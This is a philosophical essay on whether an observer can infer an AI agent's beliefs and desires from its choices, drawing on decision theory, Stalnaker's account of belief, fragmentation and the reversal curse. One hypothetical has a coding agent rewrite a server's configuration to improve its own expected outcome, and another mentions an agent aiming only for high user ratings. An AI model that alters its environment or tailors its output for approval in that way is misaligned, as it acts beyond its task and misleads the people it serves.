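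One could treat constant utility as a convention, but according to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, no observed choice could refute it. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accept that the probabilities are not unique and offer an economic reason for selecting one set. Another response is that the difference between the two agents is only notational, like the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* rejects this, arguing that two descriptions can yield the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. That seems right here, since only one of the agents has an opinion about which file the server reads.

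The agents would behave differently if they could affect which state they were in. Suppose each is sure to win in either state, and can also rewrite the server so that it reads config.yaml. The confident agent has no reason to do so, but doing so would raise the undecided agent's expected utility from 1 to 1.6. Baccelli reports that decision theorists commonly think choices can reveal credences only when the agent has this kind of influence. He disagrees, and argues that the problem is less severe for some alternatives to expected utility theory.

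Rescaling is less of a problem for Stalnaker's all-or-nothing beliefs than for credences, because replacing one set of non-zero credences with another does not change which worlds the agent rules out. But if an agent's choices never depend on what would happen in some state, the agent might have ruled that state out or might not care what happens there.

### Whether a language model has the options Savage requires

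With three kinds of world (direct, copy and separate) and two outcomes, Savage's agent would have preferences over 2³ = 8 acts. The agent in the port case has four of them, since it can edit either file, both or neither. Editing both changes the port in every world and editing neither leaves it alone in every world, so the agent does have two constant acts. But none of the four produces one outcome in direct worlds and the other in copy worlds.

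A coding agent could fill the gap by writing a script that checks for a start-up script and edits both files only if it finds one. The port would then change only in copy worlds. An observer could ask the agent to choose between several such scripts before it has run any of the checks. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, similarly treat acts as short programs of the form "if this is true, do that, otherwise do something else".

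Constant acts become a problem when the outcomes are more detailed. Suppose a server that reads settings.json handles payments, so that locking its users out does more harm. One could keep utilities constant by treating "users locked out of a payments server" as a separate outcome. But then no act has that outcome in a state where the server handles no payments, and Savage's axioms require an act that has it in every state. Gaifman and Liu solve this "problem of constant acts" by letting utilities depend on the context. An observer who describes outcomes in more detail can capture more of the differences in utility between states but will find fewer constant acts.

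Bjorndahl and Halpern also worry that the states and outcomes in a model like Savage's may not be the ones the agent is thinking about. Their theorem starts from the agent's preferences among acts described in words and constructs the states from those preferences. This allows an agent to respond differently to two descriptions of the same policy, such as requiring that every citizen earn at least $15 an hour and requiring every business owner to pay at least that much. The approach suits language models, whose choices can depend on the wording of a prompt, but it makes a language model's beliefs depend partly on how someone describes its options.

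Scoring rules, which can elicit a person's credence, are also hard to apply to a language model. They pay people according to how accurate their stated credence turns out to be. Under the Brier rule, someone who reports a credence of x receives $1 − (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and $1 − x² if it is false, so they maximise their expected payment by reporting their real credence. But Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive the money, and that it is unclear whether it would want it. An experimenter can write payoffs into the prompt, but must then assume that the model cares about them. Payment also wouldn't solve the rescaling problem. Someone with a credence of 0.5 who values a dollar at 1.6 if the proposition is true and 0.4 if it is false maximises their expected value by reporting 0.8.

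Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal their beliefs, since models only produced probabilities for tokens and did not plan far ahead. This no longer describes coding agents well, since they can carry out long tasks and change files along the way, but Herrmann and Levinstein's point about payment still stands.

### Agents that may be irrational

Ramsey and Savage assumed that the agent is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. The observer knows how the environment works and what the agent does in every state (its policy). The observer tries to split the policy into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a "planner", which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the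 agent's biases and mistakes.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The proof is simple, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed policy. More observations would not help, since the result holds even when the observer knows everything the agent would do.

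One might expect the simplest explanation to be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner always produces the observed policy.
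- The agent gets a reward for each action the policy prescribes, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a penalty for each of those same actions, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Reversing both the reward function and the planner also barely changes a pair's length. The hypothesis that the coding agent wants to change the port and acts sensibly is about as complex as the hypothesis that it wants the port to stay the same and always does the worst thing it can by that goal.

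This result depends on the programming language used to measure length, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann show only that the absurd pairs are simple in any language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that sensible pairs are more complex, citing evidence of how complicated human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards and planners are plausible, and that people must share such assumptions because they often agree about what others want.

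The theorem is about rewards, but the same argument applies to credences, because one can pair any credences with a planner that ignores them. Stalnaker's definitions exclude most of these absurd pairs. For him, an agent that wants the port to stay the same is disposed to act in ways that would keep it the same if its beliefs were true, so an agent that knowingly does the opposite doesn't have that desire. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption. The assumption doesn't rule out rescaling, though, because the confident agent and the undecided agent are both perfectly rational.

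### Recovering a model of the world from choices between goals

An observer can learn much more if the agent accepts goals from others and is good at achieving them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can work out approximately how the environment works from such an agent's choices. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states don't change. The agent's policy uses the goal and the history to choose an action, without any randomness. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

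Let P be the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Richens and colleagues show that an observer can use the policy to calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, if P is 0.8, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06. If n is 1,001 instead, the error is at most about 0.02.

The observer makes the estimate by offering the agent a series of bets on the same event. Suppose restarting a server brings it up cleanly 80 per cent of the time, and the observer wants to recover that figure from the agent's choices. The procedure would be as follows:

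1. Give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can take action a first, then restart the server ten times and have at most k clean starts. Or it can take a different action b first, then restart the server ten times and have more than k clean starts.
2. See which action the agent takes first. This reveals which result it is aiming for.
3. Increase k from 1 until the agent first chooses a, and call that value k*.
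4. Estimate the probability as (k* − ½)/10.

The probability of more than seven clean starts is 0.68, so an optimal agent still chooses b when k is 7. The probability of more than eight is 0.38, so the agent switches to a when k is 8. The estimate is therefore 0.75, and more restarts would make it more precise. A suboptimal agent may switch a little early or late, so the error depends on δ.

This procedure resembles Ramsey's, but it avoids the rescaling problem because the observer sets the goal and judges the agent by its actual chance of success. An agent that cared more about success in some states than in others would sometimes choose the less likely result, and would fail the competence condition if it did this too often.

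The theorem does not apply to agents that achieve only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of that kind need not reveal anything about the probability that an action leads to a given state. For example, if all actions were equally likely to lead to any given state, every choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were. A single choice between two edits is similarly uninformative.

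They also ran an experiment in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned a model of it from between 500 and 10,000 random steps and used that model to plan. A simplified version of the procedure then estimated the probabilities from the agents' choices alone. For goals with a depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals. For agents trained on 500 steps, the error never fell much below 0.155, however complex the goals became, probably because the procedure was accurately recovering a poor model.

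That last result matters because the main theorem is about the real probabilities, not the agent's beliefs about them. Richens and colleagues say they have shown that a policy encodes a model of the world, but not whether the agent uses that model to plan or what it knows. They also give a version of the theorem in which the agent performs well according to its own model, which may be wrong, and the same procedure recovers that model. This version requires less than Savage's theorem, since the agent doesn't have to rank every act or be perfectly rational. But it assumes that the agent has a model and pursues the goals the observer sets.

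Language models are much better at some tasks than at others, so few would meet the competence condition for every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) replaces that condition with a separate one for each transition between states, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. An observer could then recover part of an agent's world model from the tasks the agent does well. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues for a similar conclusion about agents that can't see the whole state of their environment.

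### Predicting choices in new situations

Often an observer can't set an agent's goals and can only watch what it does. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well such an observer can predict the agent's choices when the environment changes. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to a causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on others and on unobserved factors. They also assume that the observer can see how much utility each decision produces, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it.

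Even under these assumptions, past behaviour may not settle what the agent will do next. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects whether they recover. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment is followed by recovery at each level of blood pressure. Doctors now want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two causal models agree about everything the AI has observed but differ about these new patients. In the first model, treatment 1 would help 80 per cent of them and treatment 0 would help 20 per cent. In the second, the figures are 40 per cent and 80 per cent respectively. An observer can't tell which model the AI has, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

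They also prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. Suppose recovery has utility 1 and everything else has utility 0, and the agent has no further information about the patient. The observer can rule out treatment 0 only if treatment 1 is better even under the most pessimistic assumptions about it. For patients who already had the new blood pressure, the observer uses the recorded results. For everyone else, the observer assumes that treatment 1 would always fail and treatment 0 would always work. In the example, this makes treatment 1 worse by 0.4, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. Ruling out a decision is easier if the new condition was already common, or if the observer has watched the agent in several environments. If the agent knows that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

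Some of the agent's beliefs remain hidden however long the observer watches. Bellot and colleagues count a decision as fair if the AI believes the result would have been just as good for the same person had they belonged to a different group. Behaviour in one environment never reveals whether the AI believes this, because the AI never sees what would have happened to that person in the other group. The trade-off between belief and desire also limits what the observer can learn. If the AI has its own idea of health, and the observer knows nothing about how that relates to recorded recoveries, the observer can't use its past choices to rule out anything it might do with the new patients.

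### Stalnaker's reply to the circle

Stalnaker's definitions of belief and desire are circular, so on their own they leave the same freedom to adjust one to fit the other. His reply relies on a requirement from his 1990 paper that, under normal conditions, a belief state must vary with the facts it is about. Desires don't have to meet this requirement, since an agent can want the port to change regardless of which file the server reads.

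Suppose a coding agent reads the server's code and then edits whichever file the server uses. We could say that it wants to change the port and knows which file to edit, or that it wants the port to stay the same and is always wrong about which file the server reads. Both explanations make the agent rational and predict the same edits. But under normal conditions, the state that leads it to edit config.yaml occurs only when the server reads config.yaml. That state therefore carries the information that the server reads config.yaml, which rules out the explanation on which the agent is always wrong.

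The condition is less useful for distinguishing the confident agent from the undecided one, because both respond to evidence in the same way. To separate them, we would have to require that an agent's credences match how often things are true. If the server reads config.yaml in 80 per cent of similar projects, a credence of 0.8 meets this requirement but 0.5 does not. Bellot and colleagues' grounding condition is a requirement of this kind. But an observer who uses it to identify the agent's credences can't then use those credences to find out whether the agent is accurate.

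Most of what a language model has learned about the world comes from its pretraining text. For well-known facts, that text can connect the model's states to the world. If Lyon were the capital of France, people would have written that it was, and training would have produced a different model. People also learn many things only from what others say, and Stalnaker accepts that beliefs can carry information in this way.

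But the model's state also varies with what people write, which under normal conditions matches the facts. The state might therefore carry the information that Paris is the capital of France, or that texts call it the capital. The difference matters when texts are wrong. If every biography of a minor poet gives the same wrong date of birth, the model will learn that date. A defender of Stalnaker can call this an ordinary false belief acquired under abnormal conditions, like that of a person who had read the same biographies. That reply is less convincing for a model trained on large amounts of fiction, jokes and advertising, where it isn't clear that truth is the normal case. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a model may still track the truth because doing so helps it predict text, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction and they came to track the truth about some things. Whether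 a particular model does so is an empirical question.

This user's server probably appears nowhere in the coding agent's training text, so that text can't connect the agent to the server. At most, the agent could have learned from it that projects usually keep the port in config.yaml. Stalnaker's condition probably has to allow for beliefs that an agent infers from such general information. Read strictly, it implies that an agent that edits config.yaml without looking at anything else has no belief about this server, but an experienced developer who made the same guess would surely have at least a tentative belief about it. If the agent reads the server's code first, that code connects it to the server, and an observer can test the connection by changing which file the server reads and seeing whether the agent's edit changes too.

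The coding agent's options also help settle whether its belief is about the server or about text. The edit changes the port only if the server gets its port from config.yaml, regardless of what is in the documentation. So if the agent wants to change the port, a belief that explains why the edit would satisfy that desire must be about the server. If the agent only wants to write something that users will rate highly, a belief about what users expect to read would explain the edit equally well.

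## Arguments that beliefs need finer contents than sets of possibilities

A belief about which file a server reads suits Stalnaker's account, because it is true in some possible worlds and false in others. Beliefs about arithmetic are harder to fit into it. Suppose a coding agent is writing a test for a program that correctly checks whether numbers are prime. The test passes if the answer the agent enters for each number matches the program's. For 391, entering "composite" makes the test pass in every possible world, because 391 is 17 × 23 in all of them, and entering "prime" makes it fail in every world. Since neither option's outcome varies between worlds, all the worlds fall into one cell.

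But an agent that wants the test to pass might still enter "prime" for 391, which looks prime at first because no whole number from 2 to 16 divides it. To explain this mistake, Stalnaker needs a belief that would have made the action succeed if it were true. There is no possible world where entering "prime" succeeds, because 391 is 17 × 23 in all of them. Many philosophers conclude that beliefs have fine-grained contents, which can differ even when the beliefs are true in exactly the same worlds.

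### Arithmetic, names and logical consequences

The argument from arithmetic goes as follows:

1. The content of a belief is the set of worlds in which it is true.
2. "391 is composite" and "2 + 2 = 4" are both true in every world.
3. So believing that 391 is composite is the same as believing that 2 + 2 = 4.
4. But plenty of people believe that 2 + 2 = 4 without believing that 391 is composite.

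Mathematical mistakes are even more awkward for this view than mathematical ignorance. "391 is prime" is true in no possible world, so anyone who believed it would have an empty belief state. Every proposition is trivially true throughout an empty set, so that person would believe everything. Since nobody believes everything, the view implies that nobody has ever had a false mathematical belief, as Speaks (2007) points out in *Stalnaker’s theory of belief ascriptions*.

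A similar problem arises when one thing has two names. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, Lois believes that Superman is strong but doesn't seem to believe that Clark Kent is strong, although the two names refer to the same man. If a name contributes only the person it refers to, "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" are true in the same worlds, and Lois can't believe one without believing the other. This argument relies on a disputed view of names. Someone who thinks "Clark Kent" means something like "the reporter with the glasses" can say that the sentences are true in different worlds.

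The most general argument is that if the contents of beliefs are sets of possibilities, people believe everything that follows from each of their beliefs. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Suppose Q is true in every world where P is true. Then P and "P and Q" are true in the same worlds, so anyone who believes P also believes "P and Q". Anyone who believes a conjunction believes both parts, so they believe Q. Stalnaker's definition gives the same result more directly, because if P is true throughout someone's belief state, so is Q. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) gives the example of first-year students who accept the basic axioms of arithmetic but don't believe Fermat's Last Theorem, which plausibly follows from them. The argument from arithmetic is a special case, since a necessary truth follows from everything.

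### Soames's argument

One option is to keep sets but fill them with something finer than possible worlds, such as impossible worlds where 391 is prime or small situations that leave most questions open. Soames (2007) argues in *Why Propositions Can't be Sets of Truth-Supporting Circumstances* that this fails however fine-grained the circumstances are.

His argument uses "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", ancient names for the evening star and the morning star. Both are the planet Venus, but the ancients didn't know that. Stern (2025), in *Doxastic Semantics and Ways of Believing*, a draft paper, sets out the steps:

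1. The ancients believed that "Hesperus" refers to Hesperus and "Phosphorus" refers to Phosphorus.
2. So they believed that "Hesperus" refers to Hesperus and "Phosphorus" refers to Hesperus.
3. So they believed all of that and also that there is something to which both names refer.
4. So they believed that there is something to which both names refer.

The first line seems true and the last seems false. Step 2 assumes that a name refers to the same thing in all circumstances, so swapping one name for the other doesn't change the content. Step 3 adds that there is something to which both names refer. This is true wherever both names refer to Hesperus, so adding it doesn't change the set of circumstances, and if belief is a relation to that set, it doesn't change the belief either. Step 4 assumes that people who believe a conjunction believe its parts. According to *Propositions, Circumstances,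 Objects*, Soames makes the same assumption about saying, knowing and proving.

There are several ways to respond to this argument. Step 2 fails if names don't refer directly to things, although Stern notes that the argument was never mainly aimed at people who hold that view. Step 3 fails on "exact truthmaker" theories, on which a circumstance makes a sentence true only if all of it is relevant to the sentence's truth. On these theories, the circumstances that make "P and Q" true aren't simply those that make both P and Q true. Soames keeps all the assumptions about names and belief reports, and rejects the idea that contents are sets of circumstances.

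Soames's argument is about what belief reports mean, and is less of a threat to an account of how beliefs guide action. A set of possible worlds represents the ancients' state of mind quite well. It contains worlds in which people use "Hesperus" for a body they see in the evening and "Phosphorus" for a different body they see in the morning. Someone with that belief state would look for two planets. The difficulty is explaining how the first line could truly report this state when the last line doesn't. Stalnaker's explanation is that belief reports don't always relate a person to the proposition that the reported sentence expresses.

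### Ignorance of what a sentence expresses

Stalnaker's "metalinguistic" reply is that people who seem not to know a necessary truth lack information about language. On this view, everyone believes the one proposition that is true in all worlds, but someone may not know that the sentence "391 is composite" expresses it. That fact is contingent, because the same marks could have meant something else.

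The reply works well in simple cases. In Stalnaker's example, O'Leary doesn't know what "fortnight" means, so he doesn't believe that a fortnight is fourteen days. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, imagines walking around in a T-shirt and saying he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He is sure it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, so he is unsure only about the Fahrenheit scale.

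Stalnaker also argues more generally that if someone believes one thing but not another with the same content, they don't know that the contents are the same, so they must be ignorant of the content of at least one. Sometimes this ignorance is also about the world. If what "Hesperus" refers to depends on which planet people were looking at when they named it, someone who learns that Hesperus is Phosphorus learns about both words and astronomy. Similarly, when two paths lead to the same file, a coding agent may believe that the file at one path sets the port but doubt that the file at the other does, because it hasn't ruled out possible worlds where the paths lead to different files.

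Mathematics is the hardest case for this reply, because people who speak different languages seem to share mathematical beliefs. The ancient Greeks believed that the square root of two is irrational, although they never used our words or numerals. Stalnaker answers that their sentences and ours can share an abstract structure, and that we both have information about sentences with that structure. He also describes English speakers who grow up using base eight, so that their "twenty-six" means 22 and their "one hundred" means 64. A child there believes something she would express as "twenty-six times one hundred equals twenty-six hundred". Her sentence means that 22 times 64 is 1,408, but it seems wrong to say she believes that. Stalnaker concludes that simple arithmetical beliefs aren't really about numbers independently of how people write them.

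If people wrote numbers in base twelve, "391" would mean 3 × 144 + 9 × 12 + 1 = 541, which is prime, and entering "prime" would make the test pass. So the metalinguistic reply would fit an agent that entered "prime" because it thought "391" was in base twelve. But the coding agent in the example knows that the number is in base ten. It also knows what every symbol means and how to multiply, and it follows from what it knows that "391 is composite" is true.

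Speaks makes this objection in general form. Suppose an agent believes that a sentence means that Fermat's Last Theorem holds. The theorem is true in every world, so this belief entails that the sentence is true. If beliefs are sets of possibilities, they are closed under consequence, so the agent also believes that the sentence is true. The metalinguistic reply therefore cannot explain the agent's ignorance as ignorance of whether the sentence is true. Stalnaker accepts a version of this problem. As Bjerring and Tang report, he grants that he can know that the axioms of a logical system express truths and that its rules preserve truth, without knowing of every theorem that it expresses a truth.

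Some mistakes don't seem to involve sentences at all. Schwarz describes making a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. Someone could explain the danger by listing the opponent's possible moves and Schwarz's replies. Schwarz already knew each of those moves was possible, but he hadn't put the information together. The philosopher Hartry Field, whom Bjerring and Tang quote, compares two impossible beliefs. Someone who thinks they can trisect a 60-degree angle will reach for a compass, while someone who thinks a certain map needs more than four colours will reach for coloured pencils. Field doubts that different attitudes to sentences can explain this difference.

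### When the options are sentences

The metalinguistic reply seems to suit language models better than chess players, since much of a model's behaviour is writing sentences. Stalnaker supports his view of mathematics by pointing out that mathematical beliefs mainly lead people to calculate, construct formulas and write proofs. If a model can only answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether 391 is prime, it is natural to say its belief is about which answer is correct English.

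But this could make every belief of such a model a belief about text. Suppose a room is either warm, at 15 degrees Celsius, or cold, at 5 degrees, and that "50 degrees Fahrenheit" might mean 10 degrees Celsius, as it actually does, or 20. A model can write a sentence about the temperature, and it may also control a heater that should be off if the room is warm.

| Option | Warm, 50 °F is 10 °C | Warm, 50 °F is 20 °C | Cold, 50 °F is 10 °C | Cold, 50 °F is 20 °C |
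|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write "It is above 50 °F" | true | false | false | false |
| Switch the heater off | right | right | wrong | wrong |

If the model can only write the sentence, the worlds fall into two cells, those where the sentence is true and those where it is false. No combination of these cells contains just the worlds where the room is warm. Relative to this choice, the model can believe that the sentence is true, but it can't have a belief that is only about the temperature. If the model also controls the heater, there are three cells, and the two warm worlds are separate from the cold ones. The model can then believe that the room is warm and have a separate belief about the Fahrenheit scale.

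Giving the model more sentences to choose from would also help. If the meaning of "Celsius" isn't in doubt, the option of writing "It is above 10 degrees Celsius" separates the warm worlds from the cold ones, just as the heater does. The meanings of all the model's words might still vary together, and even the command to the heater is a string that works only if the heater's software reads it correctly. But a person's hand also moves only if the nerves connect to the right muscles, and we don't conclude from this that people have beliefs only about their nerves. The worry is serious for a model whose choices are all answers to one kind of question, but much weaker when different sentences and actions all depend on the same fact about the world.

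A system can also believe that a sentence is true without having the belief the sentence expresses. In Stern's example, Max believes that Goldbach's conjecture is true because a brilliant friend told him so. He has no idea what the conjecture says, so he doesn't believe that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. A model that has only encountered the sentence "391 is composite" in its training text might be like Max. It could write the sentence when asked but be unable to choose the right value in the prime-number test or give a factor of 391. We would need to observe several kinds of choice to tell such a model from one that understands the sentence.

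### Fragmented belief

Stalnaker's other reply is that a person can have several belief states at once. In *Inquiry*, he says that someone may be disposed to act on one belief state in some contexts and on a different one in other contexts. Both sets of dispositions can be stable, so the person needn't be switching back and forth. Each belief state contains everything that follows from it, but the person may fail to combine what is in different states. Bjerring and Tang retell how the philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

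Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, develop this idea by asking what information an agent can use immediately for a given purpose. An ordinary phone book and a "reverse" phone book, which lists entries by number, contain the same information, but only the reverse book lets a reader quickly find out whose number they have. Memory can work the same way. For example, Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H, but if they ask for the name of the person in 23-H, he can't remember it.

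It isn't enough to say that Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, because that would predict that he can answer both questions. Saying that he doesn't believe it would predict that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo instead use an "access table", which lists kinds of choice and the information available for each. For an agent that can multiply but doesn't recognise 391 as a product, part of the table might be:

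| Kind of choice | Information available |
|---|---|
| Giving the product of 17 and 23 | "17 × 23 = 391" is true |
| Saying whether 391 is prime | nothing relevant |

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021), each row of the table has its own probability function, and an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility according to the row for its current choice. The ordinary rule of maximising expected utility is the special case where the table has only one row.

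Access tables can also represent an agent whose choices conflict. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but helps an artist draw a fat man with no beard. If we called her undecided, we would wrongly predict that she hesitates. If we said she believes both descriptions, we could not distinguish her from a second witness who picks beardless men and describes bearded ones. Her access table has one row for recognising faces and another for producing sketches, so we can use it to predict what she does in each case.

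Elga and Rayo suggest that it is appropriate to say someone believes something if their table predicts enough of the behaviour people associate with that belief. They don't think having the information in one row is enough. They also warn against making the rows too specific, because a table with a separate row for every possible situation would only list what the agent does without explaining it. The rows should capture as many of the agent's rational choices as possible while remaining reasonably systematic.

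### Logical competence without omniscience

Fragmentation has to allow for ignorance without allowing just any pattern of belief. Someone who understands "and" shouldn't be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo show why a single set of credences can't achieve this balance. Suppose each sentence in the chain A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ obviously follows from the one before. If an agent's credences q respect every obvious step, then

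q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ).

So credences that respect every obvious step from A₁ to Aₙ must also satisfy q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), even if it takes a brilliant mathematician to see that Aₙ follows from A₁.

Elga and Rayo solve this by spreading logical information across the rows of the table. The row for a choice in which the agent attends to two sentences must include the information that "and", "or" and "not" work normally when applied to them, but it needn't include the same information about other sentences. They imagine that Moriarty offers Watson a bet on a complicated sentence about the weather. The first part of the sentence amounts to "it is sunny", another to "it is windy", and a third rules out its being both. Watson at first thinks the sentence could be true. As he considers each part, he updates all the rows of his table with what he has worked out, and he eventually sees that the sentence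 is a contradiction.

This theory still uses the metalinguistic reply. Each row is a coherent probability function over possible worlds, so Watson can give the sentence some probability only if his row includes worlds where the logical words work differently. Elga and Rayo consider the objection that this makes all mistakes in logic mistakes about language. For example, the logician Gottlob Frege believed that every concept has an extension, a set of the things it applies to, and Bertrand Russell showed him that this leads to a contradiction. Frege was wrong about extensions, not just about the word "extension". Elga and Rayo reply that a belief depends on the whole table, so Frege could have believed this without any row giving a high probability to something impossible.

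Bjerring and Tang argue that fragmentation leaves the same problem within each fragment. A fragment that contains the premises of a proof and the rules it uses also contains the conclusion, however long the proof is. Two premises and rules for "not" and "if" are enough to produce extremely complex conclusions. One could avoid this by dividing the mind into so many fragments that none contains both the premises and the rules. But Bjerring and Tang know of no evidence that people's minds are so divided, and they argue that such people might fail to draw even the simplest conclusions. They think the same objection applies to Elga and Rayo's theory. Schwarz similarly points out that people can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that explains this. He thinks the main problem is retrieving information in the form that a choice requires.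 *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* likewise treats representation processing as a separate approach from fragmentation.

This criticism seems right about people who reason. An access table can record that Watson needed twenty minutes to see the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why he needed twenty minutes rather than two. It can still show which choices a piece of information guides, which is most of what someone who infers beliefs from choices needs to know.

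### Language models that couldn't reverse a fact

Some language models have had a problem very like Jack's. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts, such as that a certain person composed a certain piece of music. Models that had learned a fact in the form "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that required "B is A". GPT-3, trained on sentences that gave a name and then a description, was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one when prompted with the description. The researchers found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent.

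"A is B" and "B is A" are true in the same worlds, so on Stalnaker's account they have the same content. If a model can answer a question in one direction but not the other, a defender of the account can give it an access table with the information in the row for the first question but not the second. But the model may have had no information about A at all and may have learned only that one string of words tends to follow another. The failure to answer the second question fits both explanations.

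Later experiments give some support to the first. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found that models could often answer the reversed question when it was multiple choice, with both the name and the description in the prompt. We would expect this if the information were there but hard to retrieve without a reminder. The result held when the training biographies gave the name first, but not when they gave the description first. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reduced the problem by also training models on reversed text, while keeping names and other chosen phrases in their normal order. So how much information was available for each question depended on the training, and the failure was not an unavoidable limit of language models.

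Berglund and colleagues also found that models could reverse a fact when the prompt stated it. This matters for a coding agent because it can search a project's files for either half of a fact. If its notes contain the line "port is set in config.yaml", it can use that line to answer both where the port is set and what config.yaml does. The same model can therefore have different access tables with and without the notes.

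The results also bear on Bjerring and Tang's objection that extreme fragmentation is implausible because nothing suggests that people's minds are so divided. The experiments gave evidence that, in the models tested, a single simple fact could guide one choice and not another. But it doesn't follow that every failure calls for a new row. If an observer adds a row for each prompt the model gets wrong, the table will fit all past answers and predict nothing about the next one. A row for "questions that give the description and ask for the name" is more useful, because it predicts failures on facts and wordings that nobody has tried.

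### Attributing too much

Describing beliefs as sets of worlds can also seem to attribute beliefs that people don't have. Linguists explain the use of words such as "himself" by the principle that an "anaphor" must be "bound in its governing category", which roughly means that "himself" must refer to someone mentioned in the same clause. English speakers accept "Mary thinks that John admires himself" and reject "John thinks that Mary admires himself". Most of them have never heard of a governing category and would deny having any beliefs about one.

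The philosophers Susan Dwyer and Paul Pietroski argued in 1996 that ordinary speakers do believe the principle. They think the success of linguistic theory is a good reason to attribute such beliefs, and that philosophers should explain how the attributions can be correct instead of rejecting them. They think Stalnaker's account explains this. If beliefs are dispositions and their contents are sets of worlds, a speaker can have the belief without having the linguist's concepts, just as a dog can distinguish certain molecules without knowing any chemistry.

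The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes a more cautious view. For example, Ruth knows that Chicago is the largest city in Illinois and will say so if asked. But on this view, her knowledge of the theory of meaning for English is only "tacit", because she can't think about the theory or state it.

Access tables can represent this difference. Elga and Rayo point out that cyclists usually start a right turn by steering left, but most will say they steer right if asked. The information is available to them for riding but not for explaining. Likewise, the information in the linguists' principle is available to speakers for judging sentences but not for describing grammar. Whether that is enough for belief depends on how much of the usual behaviour one requires, and by Elga and Rayo's own test it may well not be. A language model that uses "himself" correctly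 would have the information available for writing. If its training text included linguistics, it might also be able to state the principle, which would give it a stronger claim to the belief than most of the people who wrote that text.

An observer should also be careful about which linguistic theory to attribute to speakers. Suppose two theories agree about every sentence that speakers ever accept or reject, but disagree about how the brain produces those judgements. Nothing a speaker chooses to say would depend on which theory is right. Relative to those choices, a speaker can believe only what the two theories have in common. The same limit applies to language models. So describing beliefs as sets of worlds attributes less to speakers than it first seems, as long as the observer doesn't include every detail of the linguist's theory in the belief.

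### Structured contents and mental sentences

The main alternative, which Stalnaker rejects, is that contents have the structure of a sentence. According to *Illogical Belief* (Salmon 2006), each simple expression contributes one thing to the content, and a compound expression contributes something built from the contributions of its parts. A name contributes the person or thing it refers to. The content of "391 is composite" therefore contains the number 391 and the property of being composite. The content of "2 + 2 = 4" has different parts, so someone can believe one and not the other. Believing some axioms also doesn't automatically mean believing a theorem that follows from them, because the theorem's content has its own structure.

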